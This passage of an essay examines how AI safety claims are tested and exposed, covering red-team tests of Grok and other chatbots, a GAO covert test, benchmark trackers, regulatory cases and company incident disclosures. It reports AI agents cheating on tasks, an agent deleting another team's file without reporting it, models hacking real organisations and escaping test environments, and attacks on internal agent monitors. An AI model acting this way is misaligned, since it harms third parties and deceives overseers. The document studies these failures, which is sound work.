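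Less than three weeks later, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) described a test of the new limits. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok prompts to find out whether, and under what circumstances, it would still make sexualised images of people without their consent. It did so even when the reporters told it that the subjects had not consented.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* carried Reuters' finding that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many sexualised images. But Reuters found that the chatbot still produced them when asked, even after reporters warned that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated.

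X's claim was therefore more accurate for Grok's public output than for the chatbot as a whole. Reuters described the new curbs as applying to the public output, which did improve. Kapoor described them as restrictions on the chatbot itself, which is probably how most people would understand an announcement about Grok. A tester who checked only the public account would have concluded that the curbs worked.

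Telling Grok about the lack of consent was good test design. Otherwise, xAI could have argued that the system had no way to detect it. Telling it this also made the test easier for the safeguard to pass, since someone who wants to humiliate a former partner is unlikely to mention the lack of consent. A safeguard that fails when the user states the problem will probably do no better when the user doesn't mention it.

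The nine reporters' prompts were enough to show that the new limits had not solved the problem, though not how many such images Grok's users were making or what share of all requests succeeded. X and xAI did not address detailed questions about the images, and xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies". That reply gave no other explanation for the results, such as a gradual rollout, that could be tested further.

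### Safety tools for teenagers

*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), from the children's online safety campaign group Fairplay, reports a 2025 test of Instagram that began with a list of promises made by its owner, Meta. The report sets out Meta's promises on each subject before the findings. Instagram is a social network rather than an AI model, but the same method would work for a chatbot's parental controls.

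Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, tried out the safety tools in March 2025 using test accounts set up as teenagers' accounts. In June and July, researchers from Cybersecurity for Democracy, a centre based at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with Béjar to verify the results. BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims* gives the count for the 47 tools tested:

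| Result | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Working effectively | 8 | 17% |
| Reduced harm, with limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Ineffective or no longer in existence | 30 | 64% |

Teen Accounts were supposed to stop adults from messaging teenagers who didn't follow them, a claim that was especially easy to check. The Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports that adults in the test could easily message these teenagers.

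The total of 30 combines tools that didn't work with tools that Instagram no longer offered. *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says*, from tech360.tv, describes the announcements used to compile the list as spanning more than a decade, so some old tools might have had better replacements. If that was true of ten of the 30, excluding them would lower the share of tools that were ineffective or missing, but only to 54 percent (20 of the remaining 37).

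Fairplay, like Meta, had an interest in the outcome. Its report urges the US Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, and evidence that Meta's tools fail supports that case. The involvement of university researchers gives some protection against bias, although a team that had never worked with Béjar would have been a stronger check. Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading, according to tech360.tv. A dispute over named tools should be easier to settle than one about safety in general, because each side can test the tools on a new account and record what happens.

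Another team extended the method to four platforms in *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. The team asked whether each advertised tool worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, as it explains on a page of the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation. Of the 86 tools tested, 51 (59 percent) failed. On Snapchat, for instance, adult accounts could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction.

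Checking whether a child could use the tool makes this a better test of protection than checking only that the tool exists, but it also makes the 59 percent harder to interpret. The team counted a tool as a failure if the company had buried it in the settings, even if it worked once found. Whether a tool is too hard to find is partly a matter of opinion, while whether an adult's message reaches a teenager is a matter of fact. A company facing this result would need to know how many of its tools failed for each reason, because moving a button is much easier than fixing a message block that doesn't work.

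### A government auditor's covert test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO wanted to know whether someone could use popular AI products to plan a serious attack, rather than whether one company's statement about one safeguard was true. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, summarises the tests.

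According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four products from usage statistics and randomly assigned each to a scenario involving either an attack meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid. Choosing by usage guards against picking products because they are known to be weak.

GAO triggered safeguards in every product, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. But it got past them using common techniques and obtained a feasible plan from each product in less than 12 hours. It then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Many safety tests stop when a chatbot gives an answer that sounds dangerous, so these checks make GAO's result much more convincing.

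GAO's findings support the claim that these products' safeguards react to dangerous requests, but contradict the stronger claim that they reliably stop someone who keeps trying.

The test is much weaker evidence of how often such a person would succeed. GAO reported one plan from each product, and one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5 percent. Combining the four results, on the assumption that the products are equally vulnerable, raises that lower limit to about 47 percent. Both figures apply to attempts by a team like GAO's, and the agency noted that the time needed could vary with the subject and the user's experience.

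GAO also found that the information was not new. The chatbots had combined it into workable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Measuring how much time they saved would require a similar team to attempt the same task without AI. A lone novice might gain more from the chatbots than a team of professional investigators, or might fail to recognise a bad plan.

GAO's summary labels the products A to D without naming them, so buyers can't use it to choose between them. Bot Mutiny quotes GAO as saying that company officials generally told it they "will continue to improve the safety of their platforms". That answer doesn't dispute the result or promise a specific fix that GAO could test later.

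### Repeating the same test on many models

A single investigation goes out of date when a company releases its next model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, instead runs a standing set of tests on new models and publishes the results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so they don't end up in training data.

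Outside testing is a form of external validation, which means testing a product on data or users that its maker did not choose. A developer that works with the same test for months can become good at that particular test, even without cheating. It may keep adjusting a safeguard until the familiar examples pass, or choose the model version that happens to do best on them. New cases written by someone else help show whether the improvement extends beyond those examples.

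Gray Swan's results for three recent models include two measures of safeguards and one of the model's own conduct. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Chemical weapons safeguards: attempts that succeeded | Biological weapons safeguards: attempts that succeeded | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

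The cheating test gives an AI agent an ordinary task and records whether it takes an illegitimate shortcut, such as tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

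The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The headline score is an average across the scenarios, so it can hide a specific weakness. Astra's score of 0.8 percent, for example, could mean that it cheats one time in five in one scenario and never in the other 24. A buyer who needs an agent for that kind of task would want to know this. Faisal reports that Gray Swan also publishes results for each environment.

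Small differences in the ranking may not mean much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0 percent is barely outside that range and has its own margin of error, so the two could be close. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated 62.8 percent of the time, is too large to be explained by chance.

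The models' ranking can also change completely depending on what is tested. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, although they cheated more than OpenAI's. No single score from the tracker would justify a general claim that one model is safer than another.

These results are only indirect evidence about Anthropic's claim in July that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 cheated 14.1 percent of the time, more than three times as often as the later Opus 5.5. But the July claim compared Opus 5 with its predecessors, so checking it would require their scores on the same test. Alignment also includes much more than cheating. An outsider could instead ask whether Opus 5 cheated less than the previous Opus, a narrower question that Gray Swan's method is well suited to answer.

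### Who marks the answers, and who pays

Tests on this scale produce too many records for people to read, so testers often use another AI model to check them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this in its own study of cheating, using an automated monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. Researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then compared its results with examples of cheating found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The institute treats its figures as minimum estimates because the monitor could miss cases.

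That is a sensible reading when false alarms are rare, but they can matter a great deal for a model that seldom cheats. If p is the true cheating rate, s is the share of cheating that the marker catches and f is the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a model cheats in 0.5 percent of runs, and the marker catches 80 percent of cheating but wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs. The measured rate will be about 1.4 percent, nearly three times the true rate. For a model that cheats half the time, the measured rate would be about 40 percent, below the true 50 percent. Outside testers should therefore publish both of the marker's error rates, especially when they rank models whose scores differ by a percentage point or two.

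A tester's independence is harder to measure. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, according to Faisal, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its cheating test ranks an OpenAI model first, and Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company's governance.

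None of this is evidence that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, and the poor scores of OpenAI's competitors could be accurate. Gray Swan also publishes its methods and data, which gives readers less reason to worry about favouritism. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly while the questions stay private, but another laboratory could write its own questions to the same specification and see whether it gets the same ranking.

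### Attempts and attackers

Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people try to get models to break their rules. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. Of the participants, 1,179 (26 percent) succeeded at least once.

The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts. If everyone had made that many, each with an independent 2.8 percent chance of success, practically all of them would have broken through at least once. The shortfall is probably partly because a minority of skilled participants had most of the successes, and partly because many people gave up early. Someone who makes ten attempts at those odds has only about a 25 percent chance of succeeding.

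A company could accurately describe such a result as "97 percent of attacks failed" or as "one attacker in four succeeded". A buyer worried about determined attackers needs both figures. Contestants competing for prize money don't represent ordinary customers and weren't meant to, so their results shouldn't be used to estimate how often a typical conversation goes wrong.

### Why some claims are easier to confirm

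Some claims held up in these tests. Eight of Instagram's 47 tools worked effectively, and 35 of the 86 tools in the wider study passed. Grok's public account improved after X announced its restrictions.

Most of these claims concern something an outsider can see from an ordinary account. For example, someone testing a block on messages from adults controls both accounts and knows what should happen, so they don't need to know what other users are doing. If the message doesn't arrive, the block worked for those accounts on that day. Repeating the test with new accounts, on a phone and on a computer, makes a lucky result less likely.

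A claim that a safeguard has made teenagers safer is far harder to confirm, because even if the safeguard blocks everything it is meant to, they might still meet strangers through public comments or another app.

Outsiders can check claims about real harm more easily when someone other than the company records it. Police and insurers may each have a record of a car crash, whatever the carmaker publishes. Researchers can then compare crash rates for cars that drove similar distances on similar roads. But a harmful conversation with a chatbot is often recorded only in the user's account and on the company's servers. The user may not recognise the harm or want to report it, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations ended well.

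## How claims have been shown false, and how often

Outside tests, regulators, lawsuits and the companies' own staff have all exposed false claims. These cases give a partial record of how often safety claims fail. The count depends heavily on the definition of "fail", which people use for at least four different outcomes.

### Four ways a claim can fail

A claim is unfounded if it was false or unsupported when the company made it. It was false if the facts already contradicted it, and unsupported if the company lacked adequate evidence at the time, even if the claim later turned out to be true. For example, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

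Other claims are accurate at first but stop being true when the product changes. For example, Anthropic's description of one Claude Fable 5 safeguard was out of date within two days.

A company can also withdraw a promise, as Meta did when it dropped its rule against releasing models that reach its high-risk threshold. The promise was false only if Meta never intended to keep it, but withdrawing it still left anyone who had relied on it worse off.

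Suppose a company made 100 safety claims five years ago. Two were false, ten lacked evidence, 15 have lapsed and the company has withdrawn eight. A critic could report that 35 percent of the claims failed, and the company could reply that only 2 percent were false. Someone deciding whether to believe the company's next claim should probably look at the 12 percent that were false or lacked evidence, since these reflect how carefully the company makes claims. Someone still relying on an old claim also needs to know about the lapses and withdrawals.

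### Claims that regulators challenged

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose advertising is false or misleading, or that lacked evidence for its claims when it made them. It brought both kinds of charge against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision advertised its software as having "zero gender or racial bias". It also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces and told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market.

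The FTC alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, that the company's statements about accuracy and training were false or misleading. IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. In December 2023, its algorithms were not among the 100 best on one measure of error in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory.

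The FTC alleged that IntelliVision's claims about bias were false or misleading, or that the company could not substantiate them when it made them. NIST's results did show that error rates varied with sex and region of birth, but to prove the lack of substantiation, the FTC needed to show only that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim of "zero" bias. The FTC used the same alternative against the company's claim that a photo or video could not fool its software. Refuting that claim would require finding a photo or video that fooled the software, while challenging the support for it only requires asking to see the tests. Regulators' records will therefore tend to contain more claims that lacked evidence than claims proved false.

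Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was more than 98 percent accurate on every type of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing text. The claim might have been reasonable for student essays, but on AI-generated text that was not academic, the model was right only about 53 percent of the time.

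Evolv's claim was the most directly about safety. The company sold AI-powered weapons scanners to more than 800 schools in 40 US states. According to the FTC, it advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. Each half of Evolv's claim might have been roughly true at some sensitivity setting, but schools were paying for scanners that did both at the same setting.

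Evolv also advertised a report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. When a company calls a test "independent", buyers should therefore ask who designed it and who could edit the report.

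Texas brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. According to Healthcare Dive, the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model makes up. If the rates are per summary, clinicians would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no errors of that kind to support either claim. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough to check.

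The Texas attorney general called the hallucination rates Pieces advertised "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement with the company in September 2024. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The claim remains disputed and has not been proved false.

The three FTC cases also ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations. Under its settlement, Workado may not advertise how well its detector works without competent and reliable evidence, which it must describe on its website within a day of making a claim. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

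None of these agreements appears to have changed since it was made. The FTC gave final approval to its order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the January 2025 order against IntelliVision as in force. The FTC lists its court case against Evolv as pending. Texas's agreement with Pieces lasts five years, although the attorney general could agree to end it after one year.

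The FTC cancelled an order against another AI company, Rytr, in December 2025. The White House had told the agency that July to review its past orders and to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation, as Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) explains. But the Rytr case concerned a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, not a claim Rytr had made about its product, so the cancellation is little evidence of whether the cases against Workado, IntelliVision and Evolv were sound.

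The number of false claims exposed depends on what regulators choose to pursue. After the Rytr decision, a law firm concluded in an article on Mondaq that the FTC had largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do. A year without such cases would not mean that companies had become more truthful. None of these four companies builds the most advanced general-purpose models, so their cases are better evidence of how false claims come to light than of how often OpenAI or Google makes them.

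### What companies found in their own records

Some errors become known only because a company looks for them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

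The statement in the prompt was false when it was made, but Anthropic's staff believed it. Although it appeared in an instruction to a model and not in a public claim, they would presumably have told an auditor the same thing.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it gained access to real systems, or about one in 23,500. The statement "no internet access" was false in every run on a connected machine, including runs in which Claude never used the connection. Anthropic did not publish how many of those runs there were, and the one-in-23,500 rate doesn't measure how often the statement was false.

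The details also matter for claims about how Claude behaves. In four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it convinced itself it was in a simulation and published the package. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real.

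Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That description is reasonable for the connection error but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after correctly identifying the real situation. The company planned a review by METR, with access to all the transcripts, which would provide a second opinion.

A correction can contain new claims that need checking. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but published no test result to support this. It also wrote that the affected organisations had not detected the intrusions, although it had so far managed to reach only two of the three.

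Nine days earlier, OpenAI had similarly disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. It is hard to say whether the description "isolated" was false from the start. It was if the word meant that no way out existed, because the flaw was already there. But if it meant that OpenAI had closed every route it knew of, the description was true until the models found another.

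On 25 September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had passed material from its training and test systems to outside websites. The material included 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026). OpenAI had at first treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security breach, but later concluded that it was part of a wider pattern of models using misaligned strategies to complete difficult tasks. A company's first explanation of an incident may therefore need correcting too, so Anthropic's view that its own incidents were mainly operational should be treated as provisional.

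The law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Brinsa cites a later Axios report, from late September, that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had got around their restrictions, escaped test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke this behaviour. The count cannot be converted to a rate without the total number of runs.

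Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had been in its records since April. If a company has disclosed no incidents, it may have had none or may not have looked for them.

### Allegations still open

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while this was happening.

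OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, with stronger protections and parental controls. Those features have little bearing on whether its earlier statements were true. "Industry-leading" also only compares OpenAI with other companies, so the claim could be true even if every company's product were unsafe.

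To show deception, the states would have to identify what OpenAI told the public and show that it was misleading. Proof that ChatGPT harmed someone would not be enough by itself. Florida, which in June became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleges that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General. Internal documents could matter a great deal, because a court finding that staff had contradicted a public claim before the company made it would be strong evidence that the claim was unfounded at the time.

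State attorneys general are also gathering evidence outside court. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of them had asked OpenAI for information on many topics. The company said it was cooperating.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. A week later, Brinsa cited a New York Post report that the agency was drafting subpoena-like orders, which can force companies to produce documents and executives to testify. The FTC had not yet said which products or what period it was examining. An investigation is not a finding that any of the companies broke the law. According to Brinsa, the FTC also planned to request information from METR, so an outside evaluator's notes, made for another purpose, could become evidence about what a company knew.

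California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, committing to assess each new model for risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by not doing so.

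In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law, SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and a newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

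Anyone can check whether the tiers appear in the system cards, but it is up to California's attorney general and the courts to decide whether leaving them out breaks the law. The case does not clearly match any of the four outcomes, because OpenAI has not withdrawn the commitment and, according to the Midas Project, has not kept it either. OpenAI's later statement that it complied, rather than the commitment itself, could turn out to be false.

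### How long exposure took

Dates are available for both the claim and its exposure in a few of these cases.

| Statement | First made | Exposed | Delay | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision: no racial bias | Late 2018 | December 2024 | About 6 years | FTC |
| Evolv: scanners detect all weapons | By April 2022 | November 2024 | At least 2½ years | FTC |
| Anthropic: the test has no internet access | April 2026 or earlier | July 2026 | At least 3 months | The company |
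| OpenAI: each new model will get risk tiers (allegation) | May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months | The Midas Project |

Evidence against a company's claim sometimes existed well before the claim was formally shown to be false. NIST tested IntelliVision's algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and published the results, so customers could have used them to question IntelliVision's claim without waiting for the FTC. StateScoop reports that the FTC had been investigating Evolv since October 2023.

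By December 2026, a claim first made in April 2026 can have a recorded delay of less than nine months at most, so the shorter delays in 2026 do not mean that false claims are being exposed faster. If some of this year's false claims take six years to uncover, as IntelliVision's did, they will not enter the record until 2032.

### Scorecards on promises

Scorecards depend less on individual scandals because they apply the same questions to every company. For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to 3 June. Seven reviewers graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

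The index's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels. That is four of the nine companies. But the index also recommended that four of the nine publish a full safety framework, and a company that never made such a pledge could not weaken or drop it. Excluding the four without a full framework, the share is four of five.

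Some companies have since endorsed a pause on the condition that their competitors stop too. The institute notes that these proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such a conditional promise is much harder to break than the one it replaced, so a later scorecard could record fewer broken promises even if companies behaved no better.

Anthropic's C+ combines judgements on matters as different as whistleblowing policies, technical research and military use of AI, so it does not measure the share of promises the company kept. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

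Mistral objected to the index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The company argued that the approach penalises open models, because businesses that download Mistral's models decide how to use them and can add the safety controls they need. The argument is fair for some indicators, such as how well a company protects its safeguards from users who retrain the model. It is weaker against the recommendation that Mistral publish a safety framework, which a developer of open models can do as easily as any other. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral.

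Mistral was also one of four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about it. Axios adds that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel might grade more harshly than another. Judging whether a company has weakened a written pledge is less open to this bias, because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

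### Why there is no single failure rate

The share of AI safety claims that are unfounded cannot be calculated from the public record, because nobody has checked most of them.

Let c be the share of claims that someone has checked, and f the share of those that failed. The failures found so far make up cf of all claims. The unchecked claims make up 1 − c, and anywhere from none to all of them might fail as well. The overall failure rate r therefore lies somewhere in this range:

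cf ≤ r ≤ cf + 1 − c

In Chaudhury's audit, 21 percent of claims were directly verifiable. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders checked all of those and half failed. The share of all claims that are false would then be between 10.5 percent (0.21 × 0.5), if every unchecked claim is true, and 89.5 percent (10.5 + 79), if every unchecked claim is false. This calculation is generous because outsiders may not have checked every claim they could. If they had checked only 5 percent of claims, with the same failure rate, the range would be 2.5 to 97.5 percent.

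The width of the range is always 1 − c, the share of claims left unchecked, no matter how many of the checked claims failed. If only 10 percent of the checked claims failed, the range would be 2.1 to 81.1 percent, which is still 79 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to ten points would require checking 90 percent of all claims.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unchecked claims. If between 10 and 60 percent of them are unfounded, for example, the overall rate in the first illustration is between about 18 and 58 percent. But whoever makes the estimate has to choose those limits, and people who trust AI companies will choose different ones from people who don't.

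There are good reasons to doubt that unchecked claims fail as often as checked ones. Some are reasons to expect a higher failure rate, and others a lower one.

Regulators look for claims that seem likely to be false. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, so nearly every claim in its complaints will seem unfounded. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unfounded, and a regulator investigates 20 percent of those but only 1 percent of the sound ones. It will investigate 20 unfounded claims and nine sound ones, so about 69 percent of the claims it investigates will be unfounded, compared with 10 percent of all claims.

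Lawyers also prefer claims that are easy to challenge, such as an exact percentage or the word "all". A vaguer claim might be just as misleading but never reach court. The attorneys general in the state cases against OpenAI are reusing a consumer protection approach that had already succeeded against Meta, which may affect which statements they challenge.

Checking only verifiable claims can also understate the failure rate, because a company has more reason to be careful with a claim it knows outsiders can test. Suppose outsiders can verify 210 of 1,000 claims, and that 5 percent of those 210 are unfounded, along with 30 percent of the other 790. An outsider who checked every verifiable claim would report a failure rate of 5 percent, while the true rate for all 1,000 would be about 25 percent.

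A random sample would avoid both problems. If someone examined the evidence behind all 100 claims in a random sample and found 20 unfounded, the overall rate of unfounded claims would probably be between about 13 and 29 percent. Checking a thousand claims picked by a regulator, a campaigner or the company would reveal far less about that rate. However, access would be difficult because most of the sampled claims would depend on records that only the company holds.

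### The best available fractions

The fractions below count different things, so they should not be averaged. None of them is the share of AI companies' safety claims that are false.

| Fraction | Denominator | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 61 claims by 12 developers (Chaudhury) | Whether a reader could verify the claim from what the developer released |
| 28.1% | The safety claims among 412 claims in model cards and HELM reports (Mahule) | Whether the published support was so weak that the claim counted as unsubstantiated |
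| 3 of 13 | Companies in a transparency survey (Wan and colleagues) | Whether the company had published any evaluation of how well its safeguards work |
| 30 of 47 | Instagram's safety tools for teenagers (Fairplay) | Whether the tool was ineffective or no longer existed |
| 4 of 4 | Popular AI products (GAO) | Whether skilled investigators could get a feasible attack plan in less than 12 hours |
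| 30% to 64% | 392 material changes to safety frameworks (Zhu) | Whether the company's own account left out the change or, for the higher figure, described it incompletely |
| 4 of 9 | Companies in the AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | Whether the company had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause |
| 3 of 3 | OpenAI's major releases from June to September 2026 (Forlini) | Whether the system card lacked the risk tiers in OpenAI's framework; OpenAI says it complied with the law |
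| 6 of 141,006 | Test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet (Anthropic) | Whether the model gained unauthorised access to real systems |

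## Checking a claim with access inside the company

Many unchecked claims depend on records that only the company holds. Someone with the logs could find out in a day whether a filter runs on every conversation, while an outsider with an ordinary account could send messages for years without being sure. A few companies now let outside evaluators see such records, usually under an agreement that limits what the evaluators may publish, so readers who want to rely on the findings have to judge the agreement too.

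### What an evaluator can find inside

In early 2026 an employee of the AI safety nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The attacks exposed several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found new weaknesses. Customers could not have run either test, because the monitors watch agents that only the companies' own staff use. The results would contradict a claim that the monitoring has no gaps, but they don't show what share of bad behaviour it catches.

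Inside access can also change an estimate that outsiders thought they could make themselves. In November METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than they used to. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the old rate, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

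### Reading the terms

An evaluator who reads only the company's own report can spot a bad argument, but needs the underlying records to spot a false number. Nobody in the company has written down some problems, so the evaluator can find them only by testing the systems. Whoever chooses the questions also limits what the review can find. If a company asks for a review of one chapter, the evaluator will assess only that chapter, even if the worst risk is somewhere else.

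Companies may be allowed to point out mistakes in a draft review, delete confidential material, or stop publication altogether. A veto matters even when a published review states that the company never used it, because readers don't see the reviews the company blocked. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, blocks the three least favorable, and lets the other seven through unchanged. All seven could truthfully state that the company had removed nothing.

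Payment is the most familiar way an evaluator can depend on a company, but the evaluator may also rely on it for free use of its models or for an invitation to come back. Evolv's "fully independent" test of its weapons scanners, which the company allegedly helped design and edit, would have done badly on several of these points.

Finally, a reader needs to know whether the deleted material mattered. METR now puts a statement about this at the top of its reports. Sato, writing for METR after it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said that none of it had affected the conclusions. Readers still have to take METR's word for that, but they know what kind of material was removed.

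### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for advanced AI generally |
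| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examines more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company on any matter that would change the result | Not yet feasible |

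The gap between the second and fourth levels matters for reading audits today, because even a good auditor assumes that the company did not forge its records or hide a relevant system. This assumption is reasonable in most cases, but an audit that relies on it cannot also prove that the company was honest.

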